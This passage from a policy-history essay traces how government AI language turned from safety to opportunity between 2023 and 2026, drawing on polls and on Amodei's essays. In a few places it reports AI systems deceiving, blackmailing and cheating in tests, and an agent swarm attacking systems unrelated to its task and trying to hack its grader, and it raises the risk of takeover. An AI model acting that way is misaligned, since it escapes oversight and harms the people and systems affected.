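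This evidence can't rule out a less direct influence. An official who read the essays, or heard others repeat them, might have become convinced that AI would soon transform the economy and supported data centres for that reason, without quoting anyone. Drafts and internal emails could reveal this, but in Brussels it took a formal request and three months to obtain four names for a single sentence. The answer may also have described how the Commission defended the sentence rather than how it came to be written.

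## What else could have caused the turn?

Governments had their own reasons to treat AI as an opportunity, and several predate the abundance essays. The main possible causes are politics in Washington and Brussels, French industrial ambition, rivalry with China, the cost of data centres, and a backlash against the warnings of 2023.

### Elections and Europe's fear of falling behind

The obvious explanation for the American change is that voters chose a different government. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and he did. Russell Wald, the executive director of Stanford HAI, said the Paris summit marked a shift in American policy toward prioritizing innovation and technological leadership. He expected Washington to regulate less and thought Europe might become more open to innovation too.

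But Congress had started to shift towards opportunity before the election. In May 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate, a bipartisan group of senators published a plan for AI. Fortune (2024) reported that they wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI, not counting defence, and proposed no specific regulation. They left regulation to the committees, which disappointed many of the groups that had advised them.

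Two months later, at a Commerce Committee hearing on AI and privacy, the Republican John Thune promoted a bill with four Democratic co-sponsors. It would set safety rules for the riskiest uses of AI without "a burdensome audit or stamp of approval from the government", according to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-732*. So government approval, which Altman had suggested to another Senate committee in 2023, already had powerful opponents in both parties. Two weeks after this hearing, Altman published his op-ed on authoritarian control of AI, in which he no longer mentioned licences.

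The American election can't explain Britain's turn either. British voters had moved the other way, electing a Labour government in July 2024, and its ministers commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan that month.

In Brussels, the main political motive was fear of economic decline. In her September 2023 State of the Union speech, von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement and also announced that she had asked Mario Draghi for a report on European competitiveness, so she evidently saw no conflict between the two concerns at that point. A year later, Draghi reported that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European, and he blamed burdensome regulation for part of the problem. An official who believes that Europe grew poorer by missing the internet will probably see missing AI as the greater danger, whatever company heads write.

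GZERO Media's *France's AI Action Summit maps a European vision for AI* (2025) also linked the new theme in Paris to European leaders' doubts about how their early AI laws affected competitiveness. But Justin Vaïsse, who runs the Paris Peace Forum, told GZERO that Europe certainly had "a right to regulate". Fear of decline better explains why Brussels wanted more investment than why officials stopped talking about catastrophe. Rules for the most powerful models apply to only a handful of companies, most of them American, so Europe could have kept those rules while cutting red tape for everyone else.

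### France and the open-source movement

Reich compared French ambition, open source and DeepSeek to three tributaries that merged into one current, and described the rest of Europe as "eager to ride the rising tide". French ambition is the oldest and best documented of the three.

Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, foresaw much of what happened in Paris seven months in advance. Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed to a report in which the French government's AI commission largely dismissed the extreme risks as hype. Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired the commission, later organised the summit as Macron's special envoy. The commission suspected that talk of such risks was helping the dominant companies, most of them American, to justify barriers against newcomers. It objected in particular to a part of Biden's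 order that required American computing providers to report when foreigners used their machines to train powerful models. The commission thought this would slow down foreign AI and make economic espionage easier. Pouget noted that the order also imposed reporting duties on American AI companies, but this apparently didn't persuade the French.

Officials who held this view saw the focus on AI safety as American industrial policy, and saw resisting it as a way to help French companies such as Mistral, which investors had recently valued at $2 billion. France had almost stopped the EU's AI Act from passing by trying to weaken its limits on powerful models. Its government was playing down risks that it had formally acknowledged when it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

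French ministers openly sought investment. In November 2024 Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, told journalists in San Francisco that leaders who met to "only talk about safety" would miss the point, which was to build the technology for the common good. Axios' *France stakes its place as an AI hub* (2024) reported that she also wanted the summit to cover access to AI and its environmental effects. She promoted France's nuclear power and described efforts to raise capital for French AI companies from pension funds, insurers and foreign investors.

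By then Macron had been courting such investors for years. The Bertelsmann Foundation traces his campaign for a "start-up nation" to 2017 and connects French AI policy with Choose France, his drive for foreign investment. The €109 billion he announced at the summit was the largest result so far. UnHerd (2025) reported that with this package he declared France "back in the AI race".

This explanation accounts for details that the others don't. Chappaz's two additions, access and the environment, were prominent in the declaration that 58 countries signed, and Macron's speech the evening before was about his hopes for investment. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* interprets the choice of theme as part of a French effort to become more independent, which explains both details.

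The open-source movement, which promotes models that anyone can download and modify, had a related complaint, because rules that require companies to be able to withdraw dangerous models would make open release very difficult. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post reproduced in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*. He feared that a few companies would end up controlling AI. Meta was giving away its own models at the time, so his argument also served its interests.

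Amanda Brock, who heads the British open-source group OpenUK, said in Machine's *Academics and industry leaders' Paris AI summit wishlists* (2025) that the open-source movement was received better in Paris than at the earlier summits. In Washington, open-source groups gave opponents of regulation some allies besides the largest companies. Axios' *Startups and VCs step up their DC game* (2024) described them as preparing a big lobbying effort in May 2024, along with the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. But people can support open models without giving up on safety. Reich's favourite announcement in Paris, for example, was ROOST, a collection of free safety tools.

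French ambition leaves London and Washington unexplained, and also Seoul, whose summit had already dropped "safety" from its name.

### DeepSeek and rivalry with China

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration and three weeks before the summit. Americans could conclude from it that their lead over China was small, and other governments could conclude that a latecomer might catch up without an American-sized budget, so both had a reason to move faster. Reich compared the model's arrival to a flash flood that intensified the focus on geopolitical competition.

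Vance's warning in Paris about cheap technology from authoritarian regimes fits this account. He cited security cameras and 5G equipment, and told his audience that if a deal seemed too good to be true, they should remember that "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product". Listeners could easily apply this to a free Chinese chatbot.

DeepSeek can explain at most part of the turn, because it came too late to affect the summit's name, the Republican platform or the first two essays. The broader rivalry with China is old enough to have affected them, but it doesn't always lead to the same policy. Amodei used it in 2023 to argue for strict rules on American companies, and Cruz used it in 2025 to argue against them. The administration also didn't always put rivalry first, as its decision on H20 chips showed.

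DeepSeek also doesn't easily explain the enthusiasm for data centres. If good AI had suddenly become much cheaper to build, governments might have concluded that they needed less computing power. Amodei argued in his essay on export controls that companies would spend the savings on training smarter models, and some governments may have agreed. But France could not have assembled €109 billion of investment in the three weeks after R1 appeared, so most of its plans must have been under way already. DeepSeek probably made the competition frame more urgent without changing what governments wanted to build.

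### The cost of data centres

Money is the leading candidate for a common cause because it could have affected companies and governments at the same time. Training and running advanced models takes data centres that cost billions of dollars. To pay for them, a company has to persuade investors that AI will earn enormous sums. It also needs land, permits and electricity, which governments largely control. The company's head therefore has good reason to promise prosperity to both investors and governments. Governments want the construction, the jobs and the computing power, so they have reason to court the company. These incentives could lead companies and governments to talk about growth without either having persuaded the other.

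Several observations from Paris support this, besides what OpenAI's executives said about their private meetings. Vance cited an estimate that AI spending would total about $700 billion in 2028, over half of it in the United States, and said AI could not take off unless the world built the energy infrastructure to support it. The summit ended with a business day for thousands of entrepreneurs, which Axios likened more to a start-up conference than to the earlier summits. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group Control AI, had complained beforehand that France seemed to want an industry fair.

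Many of the leaders' texts also appeared close to large investments, as public announcements by the companies show:

| Text | Date | Nearby investment |
|---|---|---|
| *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (Altman) | 24 February 2023 | Microsoft announces a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, January 2023 |
| Extinction statement (Altman, Amodei and others) | 30 May 2023 | Anthropic raises $450 million, 23 May 2023 |
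| *The Intelligence Age* (Altman) | 23 September 2024 | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, 2 October 2024 |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei) | October 2024 | Amazon invests another $4 billion in Anthropic, 22 November 2024 |
| *Three Observations* (Altman) | 9 February 2025 | OpenAI announces a $40 billion round at a valuation of $300 billion, 31 March 2025 |
| *Personal Superintelligence* (Zuckerberg) | 30 July 2025 | Meta tells shareholders it expects to spend $66–72 billion on capital projects in 2025, the same day |

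These coincidences do not prove motive, because AI companies were raising money so often that almost anything their leaders published would have appeared within a few weeks or months of a deal. The two warnings at the top of the table also appeared close to deals, and Anthropic raised $450 million a week before Amodei signed a statement about extinction. Alarming statements evidently didn't deter investors. In March 2025, a few weeks after it had called the Paris summit a missed opportunity, Anthropic announced a valuation of $61.5 billion, more than three times the figure Hays had given in November.

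Large rounds also take a long time to negotiate. When *The Intelligence Age* came out, the press was already reporting the approximate size and price of OpenAI's deal, so the essay could have done little to persuade those investors. Altman may have been thinking of future investors, though. Establishing motive would require something like an internal email in which someone discusses an essay as part of a fundraising campaign.

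Comparing leaders by how much outside money they needed is more informative. Hassabis and Suleyman worked for companies that could pay for most of their data centres out of profits, and both continued to warn of catastrophe. Altman depended heavily on investors, and his position changed the most. Amodei also depended on investors. He became more hopeful in tone and asked less of government for a while, but he gave the same odds of disaster as before. Pichai could draw on Google's profits and still sounded more optimistic than almost anyone. The need for outside money therefore fits the positions of three of these five leaders well and Amodei's partly.

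The cost of computing explains why infrastructure became a main subject of AI policy, but not why many officials came to regard safety as an obstacle. People can want both data centres and safety rules. A government can make testing a condition of a permit, and Altman asked for AI licensing in 2023 while building up a very expensive company.

### Backlash against the warnings

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, answered the extinction statement within a week. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe the technology is dangerous, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from regulation, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). The names come from Prohibition in the United States, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers made money from. Andreessen thought the Bootleggers usually win.

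Andreessen later told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote the essay because the "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", and in Brussels and other capitals. Demands for regulation had reached the point where he felt he "couldn't just let that continue" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). This is unusually direct evidence for a backlash, because Andreessen himself says the alarm provoked him to write. But he also has a stake in the debate, since he invests in technology companies that regulation might hold back.

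Andreessen's second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), published on 16 October, was more extreme. He wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives and that preventable deaths of this kind were "a form of murder". He claimed that a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society had gone by names including "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management". He also wanted to make intelligence and energy so abundant that physical goods would become as cheap as pencils. Altman later made a similar promise in *The Gentle Singularity*, but he had written about abundance before either of Andreessen's essays appeared.

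The manifesto did not persuade everyone. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that he would have made a powerful case if he had stopped after describing the lives AI could save, before listing his enemies. Two weeks after the manifesto appeared, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration.

A milder version of the argument, that regulation would favour the largest companies, spread more easily. Fortune's *Big tech warns regulation stifles AI innovation* was already calling it "popular" in September 2023. Fortune quoted a blogger who thought AI would be an existential risk over the coming decades but opposed regulating it for now, because he expected developers to move abroad. People could evidently join the backlash without rejecting the warnings about AI's risks.

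Vance, then a senator, took up the argument about large companies at the Commerce Committee hearing on 11 July 2024. He said he had some worries about AI, such as chatbots that help predators reach children. But he said that chief executives, especially of large companies with an advantage in AI, often came to talk about its "terrible safety dangers" and to ask Congress to regulate quickly. He feared that regulating under pressure from them would help them and not American consumers. Senator Eric Schmitt went further and described "an unholy alliance" between the Biden administration and big technology companies. Morgan Reed, a witness who represented small software firms, told Schmitt that if a federal agency licensed large language models, the licences would go to companies worth trillions of dollars.

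Trump chose Vance as his running mate four days later, and VentureBeat's *Trump V.P. pick J.D. Vance praised for comments seemingly in support of open source AI* described supporters of open-source AI sharing Vance's remarks approvingly. Vance made the same argument to heads of government in Paris, saying that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

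This is the clearest case of a senior official responding to company leaders' warnings rather than their optimism. Vance saw the warnings as a reason to distrust regulation, a view he had expressed publicly before *The Intelligence Age* appeared. It is uncertain where he got it. Third Way's *Who Has JD Vance's Ear on AI and Should We Be Concerned* notes that Andreessen had invested in Vance's venture capital firm, but Vance had worked in the industry himself and could have heard the argument from many people.

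The argument has some force against licences, because lawyers and paperwork cost a small company proportionally more. But by the time he made it in Paris, it no longer described what large companies wanted. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all opposed California's SB 1047, and Altman had stopped asking for licences. Reich thought DeepSeek's success disproved the idea that calls for safety were merely corporate protectionism. That goes too far, since an established company has more reason to want protection when a cheap rival appears. The argument made in Paris could still have influenced policy, even if it was wrong.

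Another backlash came from people who wanted governments to pay more attention to harms AI was already causing. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in London about an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Some researchers complained that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from problems such as bias. These critics had little in common with Andreessen, and their objections would lead to policy more concerned with work, fairness and access than with growth, which is roughly what the Paris declaration contains.

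Bouverot gave a version of this history shortly before the summit she had organised. She said that Bletchley took place at the height of excitement about ChatGPT and similar tools, when there was "a bit of a science fiction moment", and that the world had since moved on. Asked about AI escaping human control, she said there was no evidence of that risk yet. She also said that France had not caused the change in the debate. But she had taken a side in that debate, as her commission had been dismissing the extreme risks as hype since March 2024.

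Amodei came to a similar conclusion from the other side of the debate. In January 2026 he wrote that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. He said they used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought it was clear even then that "a backlash was inevitable" and that the subject would become polarised. By 2025 and 2026, he wrote, "AI opportunity, not AI risk" was driving many political decisions.

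Amodei called the backlash inevitable after it had happened, but he had told Fridman in November 2024 that clumsy rules might turn people against all regulation. He is less convincing when he blames social media accounts. Andreessen wrote his first essay just after the heads of the leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a statement warning of extinction, and Vance complained about chief executives. If the backlash explanation is right, the leaders' warnings did more to cause the turn than their optimism did.

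The delay is the weak point of this explanation. Andreessen and his allies were making their case by June 2023, but over the following year governments held a safety summit, founded safety institutes and passed the EU's AI Act. The backlash shaped American policy mainly after the 2024 election brought people who agreed with it into office.

### Which explanations leave room for the essays?

Three other explanations compete with the claim that Altman's and Amodei's abundance essays mattered, at least for the decisions they cover. If French ambition explains the Paris summit, its name and themes would have been the same without the essays. If the election explains why Biden's order fell, Trump would have revoked it anyway. If Draghi's report explains the new mood in Brussels, von der Leyen would still have sought investment. These explanations leave more room for the essays to have influenced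 what came later, such as the detail of the American AI Action Plan.

The backlash explanation competes with that claim more directly. On this view the leaders did have influence, but in the opposite direction, because their warnings put people off. The essays then look more like an attempt to win those people back. Amodei's essay partly fits, since he wrote that fear was not enough to motivate people.

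Even if the cost of data centres and rivalry with China drove the turn, the essays could have had a small reinforcing effect by making officials bolder about plans they already had. A minister who already wants a data centre can defend the expense more easily if famous company heads predict that AI will transform the economy within a few years. The same forecast makes losing to China sound worse. But officials could also get these forecasts from interviews, hearings and private meetings, so even this small effect may owe little to the essays.

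## Did the public follow, and did the opportunity language last?

Americans did not become more hopeful about AI when their government did. By late 2026, several company leaders were asking for a slowdown and the government had begun to hold back powerful models, though its officials still talked about AI much as Vance had in Paris.

### What the surveys found

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally.

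| Survey | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | A year before ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | Two months after the extinction statement |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | A month before *The Intelligence Age* |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | Four months after the Paris summit |
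| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | The month of a US order on early access to models |

Public concern about AI rose by 14 points in under eight months and then stayed about the same. The rise coincided with the company heads' warnings, but millions of people also first tried a chatbot in those months, so the warnings may have had little to do with it. Concern fell by two points between 2023 and 2025, as official language became more optimistic. A change that small may be chance, since the 2026 survey, of 3,488 people, has a margin of error of 1.8 points. If official optimism reassured anyone, the effect was too small for these surveys to detect.

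Another series of polls also fits the idea that the public followed its leaders, at least for a while. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025. It then rose to 39 percent in May 2026, although the White House was as enthusiastic as ever. Adults under 30 didn't follow even between 2023 and 2025. Their share rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026, so their opinion of AI worsened even in the year when official language changed most.

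A third pollster recorded growing pessimism about AI after Paris. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34 percent expected more good than harm. The share expecting more harm had risen 11 points since April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

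These differences are partly due to wording. Pew and Gallup offer a middle answer, which many people choose, and Quinnipiac doesn't. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys of randomly recruited people to check whether the overall picture depends on such choices. In all five, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively.

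Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the worry, since about half of American adults used chatbots by February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to a separate survey of 5,119 people by Pew Research Center (2026). Jobs are a likelier reason. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 to 71 percent between Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys. This pessimism extends beyond the United States. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a survey of 37 countries, but the survey covers a single year and so can't show whether opinion had changed.

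The administration's optimism about AI was most likely to persuade Trump's supporters, but conservatives were about as worried in 2026 as in 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 45 percent of conservatives worried in 2023 that AI might end humanity and 44 percent did in September 2026, while the share of liberals rose from 42 to 61 percent. The administration may have kept conservatives from growing as worried as liberals did, or liberals may have come to distrust a technology that Trump had embraced. YouGov polls people who have signed up to take surveys, a method that Roser excluded because it can give very biased results, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

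By the autumn of 2026, the public's views were closer to the company heads' 2023 position than to the speeches in Paris. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 86 percent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about its scientific benefits.

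### Does one frame crowd out another?

Anyone who describes a turn from safety to opportunity assumes that talk of one draws attention away from the other. Critics of the Bletchley summit made a similar assumption when they complained that talk of extinction distracted people from harms such as bias.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harms, or a source of benefits. They then asked participants how much they worried about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every case, participants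 worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

People can evidently hold several worries about AI at once, just as more than a third of Pew's respondents are equally excited and concerned. But this kind of experiment measures the effect of a few headlines, and years of one-sided coverage might do more. Governments also face limits that readers don't. A summit lasts two days and a minister gives one speech, so discussing data centres leaves less time for loss of control. One frame may therefore displace another on an official agenda without displacing it in people's minds, which would help explain why the turn in official language had so little effect on public opinion.

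### Amodei in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Amodei wrote that opportunity was driving many political decisions. He thought this was the wrong time to stop worrying, because the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He wrote that a national security adviser would worry that this country of geniuses had hostile goals of its own, that terrorists would use it to cause mass destruction, that a dictator or company would use it to seize power, that it would put everyone else out of work, and that it would change the world too fast for society to cope.

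On the first of these, Amodei tried to find a position between two extremes. He disagreed with people who think AI systems can't turn on their makers because developers train them to follow instructions, pointing out that systems in tests had already deceived, blackmailed and cheated. He also disagreed with those who think catastrophe is close to inevitable. They reason that power is useful for almost any goal, so a system trained on many different tasks will learn to seek it. Amodei objected that this treats a model as single-minded, when models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. But he accepted a weaker version of the argument. He thought models are dangerous because they behave in strange ways that nobody predicts, some of that behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and they are becoming more capable, even if nobody can say exactly how a disaster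 would happen.

Amodei's warning was much stronger than the regulation he requested. He wanted "limited rules" for now, and stricter ones only if better evidence of danger emerged. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, nonetheless thought the essay more worth reading for its remedies than its warnings.

By June he had decided that the evidence was in. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gave as his main example Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities posed a risk to banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He now wanted government to treat the most powerful models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft:

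- An independent body would have to test every model above a set threshold of computing power for four dangers, namely cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.
- The government could block a model that failed, or have it withdrawn, but only because of those four dangers and with protection against political favouritism.
- Developers would have to guard their models against theft and promptly report serious incidents.

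He also explained why he had asked for less before. Transparency laws, export controls and better data on jobs were "not enough", he wrote, but had seemed to be all that was possible. In his account, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have missed them. This explanation fits his 2025 requests well but is hard to reconcile with his Senate testimony of July 2023, where he had already asked for compulsory tests. The June 2026 proposal largely returned to that position.

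On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than he ever had, calling on companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the rate at which they made models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet.

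His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access its own employees had, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states, if anyone could find a way to verify it.

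Amodei did not concede that the 2023 pause letter had been right. He wrote that developers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time, because the models were then too simple to show the faults that matter. He compared studying them to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. The models of 2026 had plenty of faults to study. His argument is reasonable for alignment research, but it leaves out that a pause might also have given legislators more time, and he had complained in June about how slowly they move.

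The fourth essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 30 November and outlined a possible law. It combined Amodei's earlier requests for risk assessments, tests and resident evaluators with a speed limit, to prevent AI systems from taking over the work of improving themselves, and further measures to pace the whole industry. He still rejected a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable.

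The essay also announced that Anthropic had put off the main phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision and calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a short time to solve alignment, but Anthropic gave up time in that race, while the extinction statement and the abundance essays required no sacrifice.

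In ten months, Amodei went from requesting limited rules to requesting a legal speed limit. His tone grew more urgent, but his forecast of abundance stayed the same. The September essay opens with the hope that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, almost exactly as in *Machines of Loving Grace*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) called such openings the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays, because they assert, without argument, that all can turn out well.

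### Altman and the others

Within two days of Amodei's September essay, the leaders of some of the largest AI companies had joined him in calling for a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

Altman began moving back towards caution in April, but the change is easier to see in his tone than in his requests. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September he said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That same day, OpenAI announced a new range of more independent AI products, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Delaying a share sale is a real concession to safety, but a smaller one when the money is available elsewhere. Mowshowitz counted OpenAI among the companies that wanted to pace development.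 None of this goes as far as the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023, which would have taken such decisions away from OpenAI.

Over the summer, Hassabis had already backed tests before release and Zuckerberg had opposed delay, so Zuckerberg had kept the most of the optimism of 2025.

Some of the pressure on the companies came from their own staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in early September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Amodei called for a slowdown days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called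 the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls.

These departures and essays made AI risk a national subject again, and pollsters rushed to ask about it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported one such poll four days after Amodei's essay. But most of the people who were worried that autumn had been worried before the leaders' essays and departures. Pew's 52 percent and Quinnipiac's 55 percent both date from before September.

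### Governments in 2026

The fourth international AI summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. The Indian hosts called it the AI Impact Summit, the third in a row without "safety" in its name, and organised it around people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. Delhi continued the shift Paris had begun from safety towards development and access.

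In Washington, official practice changed before official language did. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its next model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and, as its title indicates, treats them as licensing in practice.

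The administration had come to power promising to clear away AI rules, but it arrived at something close to the licensing system that Altman proposed in 2023 and rejected in 2025. Its version had fewer safeguards, because a licensing agency would have published standards and companies could have known in advance how to meet them. That difference is relevant to Amodei's request in June for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions."

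Leaders also appear to have borrowed the 30-day limit from officials. In July, a month after the order, Hassabis proposed a voluntary review of up to 30 days, and in August Zuckerberg complained about a month's delay. The leaders and officials may all have taken the figure from the same private discussions, but the government was the first to use it publicly.

Officials still talked about opportunity. On 29 September Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism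 and *police yourselves*". That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" and promised not to stifle a technology he said would eclipse the Industrial Revolution. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

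The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. The text mentions possible future laws. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

### Words or events?

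The order of events in 2026 suggests that new capabilities and incidents moved American policy more than the leaders' language did. Amodei published 20,000 words of warning in January, but for more than four months Washington did nothing on the scale of its later response. Then Mythos Preview showed that a model could threaten banks and infrastructure, and by June the government wanted to see models before their public release. *Policy on the AI Exponential* can't have prompted the executive order, because Amodei thanks the administration for the order in the essay. He also credits the evidence, which he says had become "undeniable" in the preceding months.

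The politics make this reading more plausible. Basu called Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", so the administration had good reason to ignore him, but it still moved towards his position. It is hard to see what other than the models could have caused that shift.

The cause of the September accord is less clear. It followed what Basu described as the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, but also the resignations, Amodei's essay and a fortnight of bad polls. Any of these could have prompted it. Companies also supply much of the evidence about their own models, which gives them another way to influence officials besides essays. For example, officials learned what Mythos Preview could do largely because Anthropic told them.

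If the same holds for earlier years, officials who turned to competition and investment in the winter before the Paris summit were responding to the latest evidence, as they did again when the evidence changed. The model that most impressed governments in the weeks before the summit was DeepSeek's, which gave them a reason to compete but no new reason to fear losing control of AI. Altman's and Amodei's optimistic essays of 2024 would then probably have had little effect on policy, about as little as Amodei's grim essay of January 2026.

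However, the comparison works better for policy than for language. Mythos Preview changed what the American government did with powerful models but hardly changed how it talked about them. Neither the evidence of danger nor public demand explains why the opportunity language lasted, since most Americans had been at least as worried as hopeful the whole time.
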